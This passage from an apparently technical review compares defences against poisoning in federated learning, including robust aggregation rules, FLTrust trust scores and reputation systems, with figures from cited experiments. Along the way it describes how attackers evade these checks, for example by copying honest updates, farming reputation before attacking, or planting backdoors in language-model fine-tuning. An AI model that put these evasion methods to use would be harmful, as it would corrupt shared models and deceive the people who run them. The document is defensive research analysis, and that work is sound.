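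Even then, the proof covers only the honest clients' loss. A model with a backdoor can fit all the honest data perfectly, because none of that data contains the trigger. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore limit their paper to overall accuracy.

### Robust rules can do worse than an average

Robust rules can also do damage when nobody attacks. If 11 clients send +1 and 10 send −1, the average is about 0.05, but Krum and both medians return +1, ignoring the other 10 clients. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 20 honest clients on non-IID data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The average reached 98.8% accuracy. Krum reached 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%, and the models trained with these three rules had mostly learned the common digits.

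An attacker can exploit this by copying an honest client's updates. The copies are genuine updates, so no test of the updates can distinguish them from the original, but they give that client's data too much influence. When 5 of 25 clients did this on non-IID data, accuracy was 92.7% with averaging and 37.3% with Krum.

Two remedies make the updates more alike before the server applies a rule. In bucketing, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, the server averages random groups of updates, usually pairs. Pairing halves the variance but can double the malicious share, since one bad update corrupts its group's average. Against the copying attack, bucketing raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.9% to 91.2%, but Krum's only to 53.2%. In nearest neighbour mixing, from *Fixing by Mixing*, the server replaces each update with the average of its $n - f$ nearest neighbours. In the seven-client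 example with attackers at 10, every honest value becomes exactly 1.0, and so does the median. The paper tested the four basic rules on non-IID digit images with 4 of 17 clients malicious. Each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks was between 10% and 58% without mixing, and between 70% and 79% with it.

Plain averaging may be the best choice against some attacks. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, studied clients that train honestly on mislabelled data. Wrong labels can shift an update by only a limited amount. When honest clients' updates differ from one another by about that amount, the average's error is within a constant factor of the best achievable. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients is malicious, the trimmed mean's error bound is larger by a factor of order $1/(1-2\delta)^2$, which is about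 1.6 at 10% and 25 at 40%. In tests on two image datasets with one poisoned client in ten, the average was the most accurate when each client held a single class. With IID data, it was the least accurate in the simplest test. The argument fails if a client scales up its update, and it does not cover backdoors.

### Compared with trust scores

All these rules need an honest majority in the round and honest clients that do not differ too much. The trimmed mean and Krum also need a value for $f$, which the server has to guess. If the server trims only one value from each end in the example with attackers at 10, the result is 2.84. A trust score that uses the server's own clean data depends on that data instead of an honest majority. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) attribute the weakness of robust rules to the lack of such a trusted reference. In their tests on digit images, an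 attack designed for Krum raised Krum's error rate from 10% to 90%.

**Guarantees.** The definition of robustness covers every update an attacker could send, so an adaptive attacker cannot break the inequality, whereas many trust scores have only been tested against particular attacks. But the inequality is weak for models with millions of parameters because it sums the honest variance over all of them. If each of $d$ parameters varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$, a typical honest update lies $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the average. For a rank-8 adapter for Llama2-7B, which has 4,194,304 parameters, that distance is $2{,}048\,\sigma$. Even $\kappa = 1/3$ then allows an error of about $1{,}180\,\sigma$, and an attacker could concentrate it in one direction, where honest updates vary by only $\sigma$, without violating the inequality. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal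 Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that the median and trimmed mean can have errors $\sqrt{d}$ times larger than the best achievable.

The inequality also does not cover the distortion that arises when the server combines LoRA's $A$ and $B$ matrices separately. Suppose three clients send the number pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) for $(B, A)$. Their products are 0, 0 and 1. The median of $B$ and the median of $A$ are both 1, so the server's product is 1, which matches only the third client's.

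**Memory.** The basic rules keep no information from earlier rounds, so an attacker can add a bias in the same direction each time, too small to stand out in any single round, and let it accumulate. Karimireddy and colleagues have clients send a running average of their gradients, which reduces the random noise that can hide such a bias but not the lasting differences between clients' data. A reputation score could record the bias over many rounds, but it would also record the Basque clinic's steady deviation.

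**Computation and memory.** With 20 clients and rank-8 adapters, Krum compares 190 pairs of updates and computes about 800 million squared differences. This is less arithmetic than running Llama2-7B on a single token (a word or part of one), so a trust score that tests each client's model on text requires far more computation. Memory matters more if clients train all the weights. The server can add updates to an average one at a time, but a straightforward implementation of the median keeps all of them in memory, which takes about 270 gigabytes for 20 copies of Llama2-7B at two bytes per parameter.

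Under the coordinate-wise median, each of the four million numbers in the result may come from a different client, and bucketing or mixing makes their origins even harder to trace. Because the server does not identify culprits, it cannot falsely accuse a client. But it also never tells the clinic with the faulty export script to fix it, and an attacker can stay in the federation indefinitely.

In practice, the two families overlap. Krum computes a number for every update and uses it to decide which one to keep, so the number fits the definition of a trust score. Cao and colleagues call FLTrust a Byzantine-robust aggregation rule. The families differ in what the server does with the number. Krum's server discards it after the round. The server could also store the scores and treat them as evidence about clients, but that would be risky. In the example with attackers at 1.2, each attacker's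 Krum score is 0.05, while the honest client that sent 0.8 scores 0.30 and would look like the most suspicious of the seven.

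## Trust scores measured against clean data held by the server

The server can use a clean root dataset to score clients without assuming that most of them are honest, but the scores can only be as good as the data. Cao and colleagues introduced this approach with FLTrust, and many later defences either build on it or use it as a baseline.

### How FLTrust works

In every round, the server trains the current global model on the root dataset for as many steps as the clients train on their own data, which gives it an update of its own, $\Delta_0$. Client $k$'s trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

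$$s_k = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

The server then rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages the results, weighted by the scores:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j s_j} \sum_k s_k \, \frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert} \, \Delta_k$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5. Four clients send the updates in the first column.

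| Client's update | Trust score | Rescaled update | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 1 | (3, 4) | 39% |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | (4, 3) | 38% |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | (5, 0) | 23% |
| (−30, −40) | 0 | (−3, −4) | 0% |

The new global update is about (3.84, 2.69). The fourth client's update is so long that a plain average would be (−3.75, −7.25), which points in almost the opposite direction to the server's update.

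Rescaling removes the advantage of a long update. When Cao and colleagues left out this step in a test on digit images, attackers who inflated their updates raised the error rate to 94%, compared with 5% for the full method. Setting negative scores to zero also matters. If the server used the fourth client's cosine of −1 as a weight, it would reverse that client's update and count it as support for the server's own direction. The sum of the scores would also fall from 2.56 to 1.56, and the global update would be (8.2, 7.0), more than twice as long as the server's. In the digit test, keeping negative scores raised the error rate to 28% even without an attack.

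The server leaves its own update out of the average. That update comes from a small dataset but would always have a trust score of 1, so it would take weight away from honest clients. Including it raised the error rate from 6% to 94% under an attack designed for FLTrust.

The third client in the table is only partly aligned with the server but still keeps 23% of the weight. It could be an honest clinic with unusual data, or an attacker whose update combines useful training with a harmful change. Unlike under FedAvg, a client can't gain weight by overstating how much data it has, because the score depends only on the direction of its update. It can still gain weight by registering a second account. Two clients that both sent (5, 0) would have 38% of the weight between them.

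Cao and colleagues also derive a bound on how far the trained model can be from the best one, for any number of malicious clients. More training does not remove the whole error. The part that remains is proportional to

$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2\,d \ln 6}{|D_0|}},$$

leaving out a small term, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ the size of the root dataset and $\sigma$ a measure of how much the gradients of single examples vary in any one direction. For a rank-8 adapter on Llama2-7B and 100 root examples, this comes to about 388 $\sigma$. Reducing it to $\sigma$ would take about 15 million examples. The derivation also assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that the root dataset and all the clients' data come from the same distribution, which is not the case when a language model is fine-tuned on non-IID data.

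### The original tests

The 2021 version of the paper tested FLTrust on six small datasets, five of images and one of phone sensor readings. The root dataset usually held 100 examples, though 50 were enough in some tests. Of the clients, 20% were malicious. Under attacks on general accuracy, FLTrust's error rate was at most 4 percentage points above FedAvg's without an attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, FLTrust's error rate was between 18% and 20%, while the worst attack raised the coordinate-wise median's error rate to 82% and Krum's to 90%.

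Backdoors had an attack success rate of at most 3% under FLTrust, compared with 100% under FedAvg on several of the datasets. But this backdoor test suited FLTrust unusually well, because the malicious clients multiplied their updates by the total number of clients (100 in most of the tests), and FLTrust's rescaling cancels that multiplication.

Cao and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew every honest client's update and the server's own, and who searched for the malicious updates that would push the global update furthest in the wrong direction. FLTrust stayed about as accurate as FedAvg without an attack when 40% to 60% of the clients were malicious, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that a server with suitable clean data does not need an honest majority, at least for small classifiers. But the adaptive attacker only tried to reduce accuracy, not to plant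 a backdoor, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

### A fine-tuning test from 2026

The experiment by Perifanis and Pavlidis is closer to how people fine-tune language models, although their model classifies sketches. They fine-tuned all of a pre-trained image model centrally on ten kinds of drawing, then had ten clients train only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 drawings from the central fine-tuning as its root dataset. A company that fine-tunes a language model before handing it to a federation could also keep some of its training data with little effort.

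The malicious clients put a small pattern on 20% of their drawings and labelled them as doughnuts.

| Malicious clients | Backdoor success, FedAvg | Backdoor success, FLTrust | Malicious weight, FedAvg | Malicious weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

Across these runs and others in which the attackers only changed labels, honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43 and malicious ones 0.16 to 0.29. Every client had a positive score in every round, so the server never excluded any of them. With three malicious clients, each averaged about half the weight of an honest one. Their combined weight fell by about half, but backdoor success fell by more than 90%, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute partly to rescaling.

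With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate under FLTrust was also still rising, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, so a longer run might have ended with a much stronger backdoor. When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection because the server could only redistribute weight among poisoned updates. Those updates still received trust scores of about 0.25 because most of each attacker's data was clean, which made its update partly agree with the server's.

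The experiment favoured the defence because the attackers did not adapt to it and could change only the last layer. Each result also comes from a single run. The reported accuracy of about 97.5% is weak evidence that FLTrust let the model learn from honest clients, because the test drawings came from the central stage and ordinary federated training barely changed accuracy on them, from 97.66% to 97.64%. The clients' own drawings were harder, and a score that reduced the weight of the most unusual ones might not affect test accuracy at all.

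Other recent comparisons suggest that FLTrust is more reliable against attacks on accuracy than against backdoors. *FedReason* (2026), which uses a language model to decide how to combine updates, tested several rules on a classification task with three of ten clients malicious. FLTrust reached 86.0% accuracy when the attackers reversed their updates and 86.2% when they swapped labels, compared with about 87.8% without an attack. FLTrust beat FedReason's own method in all four comparisons under attack. In *FedBAP* (2025), backdoors succeeded 65% to 100% of the time under FLTrust in eight of nine tests. Krum kept their success rate below 6% in six of the nine.

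### When the root dataset is unlike the clients' data

The main objection to FLTrust is that it penalises honest clients whose data differ from the root dataset. In the two-parameter example, different root data might have given the server the update (0, 5). The first two clients would then have scored 0.8 and 0.6, and the third would have scored 0 and lost all its weight, even though its update was the same. *FoggyTrust* (2026) raises this problem, and *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) notes that honest clients' updates may legitimately differ from a shared reference when their data are very different.

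In their main tests, Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing the root dataset at random from the same pool as the clients' data. A real server cannot do this, because it cannot see the clients' data. They also tested root datasets with a growing share of examples from one class. The table gives error rates for two ten-class image datasets, where random guessing would give an error rate of 90%.

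| Share of root data from one class | Digits, no attack | Digits, adaptive attack | Clothing, no attack | Clothing, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 5% | 6% | 11% | 14% |
| 40% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| 60% | 8% | 13% | 15% | 90% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% | 16% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate mismatch does little harm until someone attacks. With 60% of the root data from one class, the clothing classifier's error rate was only 4 points higher than with balanced data, but an adaptive attack made the model useless. An operator who tests a root dataset without simulating an attack could easily conclude that it is good enough. *XFED* (2026) also found, using a dataset of purchase records, that a more biased root dataset lowered FLTrust's accuracy without an attack and made a model-poisoning attack by 20% of the clients more damaging.

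*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a different method that also relies on clean server data. With 60% of clients training on wrong labels, using server images that looked different from the clients' images slowed training but did not stop it. The size of the clean dataset hardly mattered. Accuracy reached 89.4% with 100 images and 91.3% with 1,500, whereas a model trained on the 100 images alone never got above 28.7%. So a dataset far too small to train a good model can still help judge clients' updates. But the honest clients all had IID data, so any mismatch with the server's images was the same for each of them. The experiment therefore could not show whether the method would disadvantage one clinic in particular.

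Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *BackFed*, a set of standard tests for backdoor attacks and defences, that assuming the server has clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated learning. This seems too strong, since the server's operator can write or buy examples without taking any from clients. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had employees type on Gboard to create such data. *FL-OA* (2026) discusses a design in which a third party holds the root dataset and audits the updates together with the server, but notes that the third party's data may also differ from the clients'.

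### Proposed remedies

*FoggyTrust* proposes a separate root dataset for each group of similar clients. The server would compare the Basque clinic's updates with an update trained on Basque notes. This should work if the server knows which groups exist and can find clean data for each. Assigning clients to the right group also becomes important, because an attacker might prefer a group whose root dataset is weak. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* judges each client's usefulness relative to the others in the round instead of against a fixed threshold. The method still accepted fewer honest clients when their data differed more, and the paper suggests putting doubtful clients on probation rather than excluding them permanently.

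GuardFed addresses the shortage of clean data by generating more. In tests on tabular data, Li and colleagues gave the server 1% of the original training data and used it to generate synthetic records amounting to another 4%. Their generator, a Gaussian copula, reproduces how the values in each column are distributed and how the columns are correlated. The server trains a reference model on these data and computes

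$$s_k = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\bigr) \cdot e^{-\tau F_k},$$

where $F_k$ is the difference between two groups of people in how often client $k$'s model correctly gives a positive result, and $\tau$ sets how heavily the score penalises that difference. With $\tau = 5$, a client with a cosine of 0.6 and a difference of 0.2 would score 0.22. The server averages the updates of all clients above a threshold and ignores the rest.

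On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, GuardFed's accuracy was 65% to 66% with and without attacks, 1 to 3 points higher than FLTrust's. Its difference in treatment between racial groups was at most 0.055, much smaller than FLTrust's 0.10 to 0.24. These results don't show how much the synthetic records helped, because GuardFed also changes the score. They also provide little evidence about very unusual clients. The paper describes its non-IID setting as highly uneven, but the clients' data differed much less than in most experiments on this problem.

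A generator of this kind adds records, but it can only recombine what is in the original 1%. If the real examples include no Basque notes, the synthetic ones won't either. Since 100 real examples were often enough in other tests, size was probably not the main difficulty. Li and colleagues suggest that a language model could generate the data for other kinds of task. Such a model could write notes in Basque even if the server had no examples, but someone would have to know that Basque was missing.

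Another remedy is to compare what the models compute internally instead of their parameters. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) tested one such method, RepGuard, on intrusion detection with tabular data from computer networks. The server runs each client's model on the root dataset and compares its internal features and outputs with those of a model trained on the root data. It also considers the client model's accuracy on those data. An honest client with unusual data might do well on this test. For example, learning to summarise Basque notes changes the model's parameters but does not necessarily change how it represents Spanish notes.

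Tusar and Sazid designed their evaluation to avoid several flaws they found in earlier work. They kept the root dataset separate from the clients' data, used no test data to prepare the inputs, gave the defence no information about the trigger, and ran each experiment six times. On one dataset, with two of ten clients malicious and very uneven data, average backdoor success was 48% under RepGuard, 86% under FLTrust and 100% under FedAvg. Individual runs varied widely, and in an initial set of three runs the figure for RepGuard was 36%.

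The size of the trigger affected backdoor success more than the choice of defence did. When the trigger changed the input slightly, the success rate was 10% under RepGuard, 23% under FLTrust and 40% under FedAvg. When the change was four times as large, the rate was close to 100% under all three. But on another set of network records, FLTrust reduced the success of a strong trigger from nearly 100% to 59%. Attackers who trained their models to keep normal internal features did no better against RepGuard than ordinary attackers.

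In two further experiments, backdoor success under RepGuard fell from 49% to 12% when the server could test clients' models with the attacker's actual trigger, which it would not normally know, and rose to 71% when the server stopped mixing its own update into the global one. Much of RepGuard's protection therefore came from training directly on clean data rather than from its scores. The property that should help the Basque clinic also helps an attacker, because a backdoored model can behave normally on every root example if none contains the trigger.

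RepGuard also excludes honest clients by design. For an assumed $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, it keeps only the $n - 2f$ clients with the highest scores. With ten clients and two attackers, it keeps six, so it excludes at least two honest clients in every round. If the same clinic always has the lowest score among the honest clients, the model may never learn from its data.

### A root dataset for open-ended text

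A root dataset of a hundred images can include ten examples of each digit, but open-ended text has no fixed list of classes to cover. For instruction tuning, the root dataset would need instructions and good responses for every kind of task, subject and language an honest client might train on. In Ye and colleagues' experiment with four specialised clients, for example, if the root dataset contained no code, the programming client's score would depend on how much learning to code resembles learning the other clients' tasks.

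Suitable clean data is much easier to produce for a narrow task. Ten clinics that summarise medical notes could ask staff to write invented notes and example summaries in Spanish and Basque. A company training a general assistant would have to guess what its clients' users ask about, and its guesses would probably be worst for the users least like its own staff. Response style could also affect the scores, since a clinic that prefers long summaries may score lower if the example summaries are short.

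A root dataset meant to protect safety training would need more than ordinary conversations. In the experiments of Tao and colleagues, honest clients trained on real chatbot conversations and malicious clients trained on datasets of harmful material. Both kinds of data teach the model to answer questions fluently, so a server update computed from ordinary conversations would probably agree to some extent with the updates from both groups. The server could add harmful requests paired with refusals, so that its update would point away from answering such requests. But if the model already refuses them, these examples produce only small gradients and have little effect on the direction of $\Delta_0$ until the attack begins to work.

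The same problem applies to ordinary examples. If the model already handles the root data well, the server's update is short and mostly reflects noise. FLTrust then scores clients against an unreliable direction and shrinks all their updates to that length.

LoRA adds a technical complication. If the server multiplies a client's changes to both adapter matrices by $c$, the change in the model's weights is

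$$c\,(\Delta B\,A + B\,\Delta A) + c^2\,\Delta B\,\Delta A.$$

Halving the adapter update therefore halves the first part but quarters the second. The server could instead calculate and score the change in the full weight matrices, but it would then have to turn the rescaled result back into a pair of small matrices.

Nobody appears to have published a test of FLTrust on a large language model. Recent papers on backdoors in federated instruction tuning compared other defences. *ProtegoFed* (2026) tested Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and two newer aggregation methods, along with filters that look for poisoned training examples. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) tested Krum and the same two newer methods. Dao and colleagues' benchmark includes sentiment analysis and next-word prediction with models of fewer than 20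 million parameters, but they assume that the server has no clean data, which FLTrust requires.

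## Reputation accumulated over rounds

FLTrust computes trust scores from scratch in every round, so a suspicious update in one round doesn't lower a client's score in the next. A server that keeps reputations still needs to test each round's updates, for example by checking whether they are too far from the median. It then combines each client's results across rounds into a running score.

### Beta reputation

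Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed this widely used rule to encourage online traders to keep to their contracts. In a federation, the server keeps a count $a$ of each client's good rounds and a count $b$ of its bad ones. After each round, it multiplies both counts by a decay factor $g$ between 0 and 1 and adds the new result:

$$a \leftarrow g\,a + o, \qquad b \leftarrow g\,b + (1 - o), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

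Here $o$ is 1 if the client passed the round's test and 0 if it failed. Both counts start at 1, so a new client scores 0.5. Without decay ($g = 1$), a client that has passed eight tests and failed two scores 9/12, or 0.75. This score is the Bayesian estimate of the client's chance of passing the next test, assuming every pass rate was equally likely at the start. The beta distribution, which gives the rule its name, describes the remaining uncertainty about that chance.

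The sum $a + b$ shows how much evidence the server has about a client. A newcomer with counts of 1 and 1 and an erratic client with counts of 10 and 10 both score 0.5, but the server has far more evidence about the second. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses $1/(a+b)$ as a measure of uncertainty and excludes clients from sensitive operations when it exceeds 0.1. The system uses Beta reputation without a central server, so the participants combine updates themselves and vote on each new model. *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao and colleagues) also uses Beta counts and takes its evidence from a classifier of LoRA updates.

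### What memory adds

Suppose a test wrongly flags honest clients in 20% of rounds and catches attackers in 60%. If three of ten clients are attackers, only 56% of flags are correct, so a flag from one round is weak grounds for excluding a client. Over many rounds, however, honest clients' scores settle around 0.8 and attackers' around 0.4. With $g = 0.95$ and errors that are independent from round to round, the scores have standard deviations of about 0.06 and 0.08, so a threshold of 0.6 separates the two groups almost perfectly.

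Jia and colleagues calculate how quickly the gap opens. If honest clients pass with probability $p_h$ and attackers with probability $p_b$, the expected difference between their scores after $T$ rounds is

$$(p_h - p_b)\,\frac{S_T}{2g^T + S_T}, \qquad S_T = 1 + g + \dots + g^{T-1}.$$

With $g = 0.95$, the difference reaches 34% of its final value after one round, 87% after ten and 95% after twenty.

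The final value depends on how often the test is wrong. In this system, at least three participants each check whether an update improves accuracy on a separate part of a public test set, and the majority decides. If three participants were each wrong 15% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 6% of the time. But participants tend to make the same mistakes, so Jia and colleagues use a cautious figure of 17%. An error rate of $\eta$ multiplies the gap by $1 - 2\eta$, so a 17% error rate removes about a third of it. A longer memory reduces random variation in the scores but does not restore the lost third.

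The experiment trained an image classifier on 200 machines, using half of them in each round. The scores of reliable and unreliable machines took about 50 rounds to separate, and until then the method did about as well as FedAvg. The unreliable machines misbehaved with a probability of only 40%, so the formula predicts scores near 0.6 for them. Their reported scores were below 0.40, so the run may not have followed the formula exactly.

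If half the clients participate in each round, the server receives about 25 results per client over 50 rounds. In the instruction-tuning experiment of Ye and colleagues, two of 20 clients trained in each of 200 rounds, so each client trained only about 20 times. A reputation score that needed 25 results per client would not have separated honest clients from attackers before training ended.

### How quickly to forget

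Decay lets the server detect that a client has changed. With $g = 0.95$, a client with a long clean record has $a \approx 20$ and $b \approx 0$. If it then fails every test, the two counts still add up to 20, but $a$ shrinks by 5% each round, so the score after $k$ bad rounds is $0.95^k$. The score is 0.513 after 13 bad rounds and 0.488 after 14, so it takes 14 consecutive failures for a trusted client's score to fall below one half.

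| Decay factor $g$ | Bad rounds before a trusted client falls below 0.5 | Standard deviation for a client that passes 80% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.03 |

A lower $g$ makes the score react faster, but it also makes an honest client's score more erratic and lets a bad score recover sooner. At $g = 0.8$, a client with a long bad record needs only four good rounds to get back above one half. If the server uses scores as weights and never excludes anyone, a trusted client that starts attacking has the total influence of $1 + g + g^2 + \dots = 1/(1-g)$ full-weight rounds before its weight fades, which is 20 rounds at $g = 0.95$ and five at $g = 0.8$.

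A common response is to make trust slow to gain and quick to lose. FLARE, for example, raises a client's score by 0.05 after a good round and lowers it by 0.15 after a bad one. If the threshold stayed at 0.5, a client with the maximum score of 1 would fall to 0.10 after six bad rounds, low enough for exclusion, and would then need eight good rounds to reach the threshold again.

Under this rule, a client loses trust on average if the server flags it in more than a quarter of rounds, whether or not it is honest. A clinic with unusual data could easily exceed that. An attacker flagged in less than a quarter of rounds keeps its trust indefinitely. For example, a client that attacked in one round out of five would gain trust on average even if the server caught every attack. Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE against clients that attacked 30% of the time, just above the limit.

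*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, 2026) also penalises bad results faster than it rewards good ones, but it counts a result as bad if it is below the average reputation of all participants, so an honest client can lose trust quickly just for being below average.

### What recent systems record

FLARE's server gives more weight to whichever of its three measures (direction, distance or regularity) best separates the clients it has already flagged as suspicious from the rest. This helps if the first flags are right, but if the server has wrongly flagged a clinic with unusual data, it will give more weight to the measure on which that clinic looks worst.

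When Younesi and colleagues removed reputation decay, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 5.1 points with 30% of clients malicious. Memory therefore helped, though less than reducing the weight of suspicious clients instead of excluding them. But a record of past rounds cannot help much if an attacker passes the test in every round. The ALIE attack, in which malicious clients estimate the mean and spread of honest updates and imitate them, still cut the model's F1 score from 0.855 without an attack to 0.293 and raised its loss from 1.49 to 3.85.

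**Comparison with the client's own past.** KeTS compares each client only with itself, so that unusual data do not count against it. Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025), in *KeTS*, start every client with a trust score of 1, which can never rise again. In each round, the server calculates

$$d = 1 - \cos(\Delta^t, \Delta^{t-1}) + \lVert \Delta^t - \Delta^{t-1} \rVert$$

from the client's latest two updates and subtracts $0.1\,d$ from its score. If the cosine is negative, the score drops to zero at once and the server never selects the client again. A client whose successive updates have a cosine of 0.9 and lie 0.2 apart loses 0.03 per round. To decide whom to include, the server draws a smooth curve of how the scores are distributed and keeps the clients above the last dip in it.

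Gangwal and colleagues tested KeTS on two small image datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing, with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The attackers could see every honest update. Under six attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, KeTS kept accuracy above 82% on the digits and 60% on the clothing, compared with 83.8% and 61.3% for FedAvg without an attack. FLTrust needed more than 2,000 root examples to match KeTS on the digits, over three times as many as a client held.

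The Basque clinic would do well under KeTS, but so would a client that trains honestly on poisoned data, because its updates are just as consistent from round to round. Gangwal and colleagues acknowledge that such a client will look benign. They suggest adding a rule such as the median to deal with it, but that would bring back the problem with unusual data. An earlier system, attestedFL, has the same limitation. It checks whether a client's successive updates show that it is training towards a goal. In *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021) note that clients planting a backdoor also train towards a goal, and they limit their defence to attacks on general accuracy.

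KeTS also penalizes clients whose training improves. When the simulated attackers stopped attacking and began training honestly, their updates changed direction and the server permanently excluded them. A clinic that repaired a faulty export script could be excluded for the same reason. With LoRA fine-tuning, the server might exclude a client even without such a change. In the image tests, each client went through all its data five times per round, so its successive updates were very similar. A client that trains for ten steps on a different sample each round would send much noisier updates, and a single negative cosine similarity would be enough to exclude it.

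*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2025) weights each client by both its past record and its latest update. Each round, a client's model is scored by its distance from the geometric median. The score is 1 up to a distance of 3, then falls steadily to 0 at a distance of 7. The client's weight is this score multiplied by its reputation, which is a running average of its scores over the rounds. A client with a reputation of 0.9 that sends a model at distance 8 therefore gets no weight in that round.

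This method classified network traffic with 98.66% accuracy when seven of the ten clients were malicious. Accuracy fell to 84.77% without the reputation. It fell further, to 78.52%, with the reputation alone, because the attackers did their damage before their reputations had fallen. The model was a logistic regression with only about two dozen parameters. The method's success is surprising because the geometric median has no robustness guarantee when most clients are malicious. Presumably the attackers' models were too scattered to pull the median toward them.

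Bulyan, which combines Krum with a trimmed mean and keeps no memory of earlier rounds, reached 96.15%, so reputation may not be necessary to do well on this task. Sheikhi and colleagues write that the differences from all nine other methods were statistically significant, but six of the nine p-values they list are above 0.05.

**Trust updates chosen by reinforcement learning.** *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. After every round, the program raises, holds or cuts each client's trust based on the direction and size of the client's update and its effect on validation performance. The reward depends partly on whether the program penalised the right clients and how well the backdoor worked. Neither is available to a real server, so the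 program would have to be trained on simulated attacks, which may differ from real ones.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, the program reached 61.5% accuracy, but the backdoor succeeded 41% of the time. Its AUC, the chance that it rates a random attacker as more suspicious than a random honest client, was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Evidence from 50 rounds did not help the program find the attackers in another set of runs, where AUC fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.50 in the fiftieth and backdoor success rose from 1% to 43%.

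Palit emphasises that three simpler ways of choosing the actions reached only about 16% accuracy. The combining rule may be more responsible for this than poor detection. It multiplies each client's model by its trust score without dividing by the sum of the scores, so lowering every client's score shrinks the global model's parameters.

### A reputation repeats its detector's mistakes

If a detector catches a share $T$ of attackers and wrongly flags a share $F$ of honest clients in each round, attackers' Beta scores settle around $1 - T$ and honest clients' around $1 - F$. Bouchiha and Blanc measured these two rates for seven defences on image data, with 6 of 20 clients malicious, and used them to simulate reputations with a similar running average.

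Multi-Krum caught at least 96% of attackers but wrongly flagged about 25% of honest clients under backdoor attacks. In the simulation, honest clients ended with reputations of about 0.80 and attackers with less than 0.10. The gap between the two groups is about 0.68 in the paper's text but 0.70 to 0.73 in its table.

The text also reports that attackers' reputations reached about 0.85 under AutoDFL, which rates clients by how much their updates improve accuracy. In the table, they never exceed 0.42 under AutoDFL, and the highest attacker reputation is 0.76, under a defence called DeepSight. DeepSight flagged no clients in any of the tests. Honest clients still had higher reputations under it, at 0.97, presumably because the reputation formula also includes how far each update is from the others. The gap of 0.21 between honest clients and attackers is therefore not evidence that the detector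 works.

Reputations may sometimes favour attackers over honest clients. On images of traffic signs, AutoDFL caught only 18% of clients planting one kind of backdoor, but wrongly flagged 31% of honest clients. At these rates, Beta scores would settle around 0.82 for attackers and 0.69 for honest clients, and a longer memory would only make this wrong ranking more stable.

The simulation also doesn't show which honest clients are most affected by false alarms, because it spreads them evenly over all of them. A false positive rate of 25% could mean that the server rejects each honest client in a quarter of rounds, or that it rejects the same quarter of honest clients in every round. With non-IID data, the second is probably closer to the truth, and those clients' reputations would fall to almost nothing. Even if the errors were spread evenly, honest clients would barely keep their trust under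 FLARE's rule, which allows flags in at most a quarter of rounds.

Honest clients can lose reputation because nobody is attacking yet. Bouchiha and Blanc found that Multi-Krum's false positive rate was 7% when the attack began in round 0 and 26% when it began in round 60. They suggest that attackers who wait have more time to blend in. A simpler explanation for Multi-Krum is that they set it to reject 7 of 20 clients in every round. If all six attackers are active and it catches them, it also rejects one of the 14 honest clients, or 7%. If the attackers behave normally, all seven rejections fall on clients who have done nothing wrong in that round, so honest clients lose reputation while the waiting attackers build it.

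### Good conduct followed by an attack

An attacker who knows about the reputation score can train honestly until its score is high and then start poisoning. Jia and colleagues call this reputation farming and acknowledge that their analysis does not cover it. Decay helps somewhat, because good rounds from long ago stop counting, but it does not protect against an attacker who has behaved well recently.

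KeTS reacted immediately when simulated attackers switched from honest to malicious updates halfway through training, because the new updates pointed away from the old ones. The abrupt change made this a favourable test. HRA's score for the current round would also catch a sudden large deviation. This is little evidence that either method would catch a small backdoor that hardly changes the direction or size of an update.

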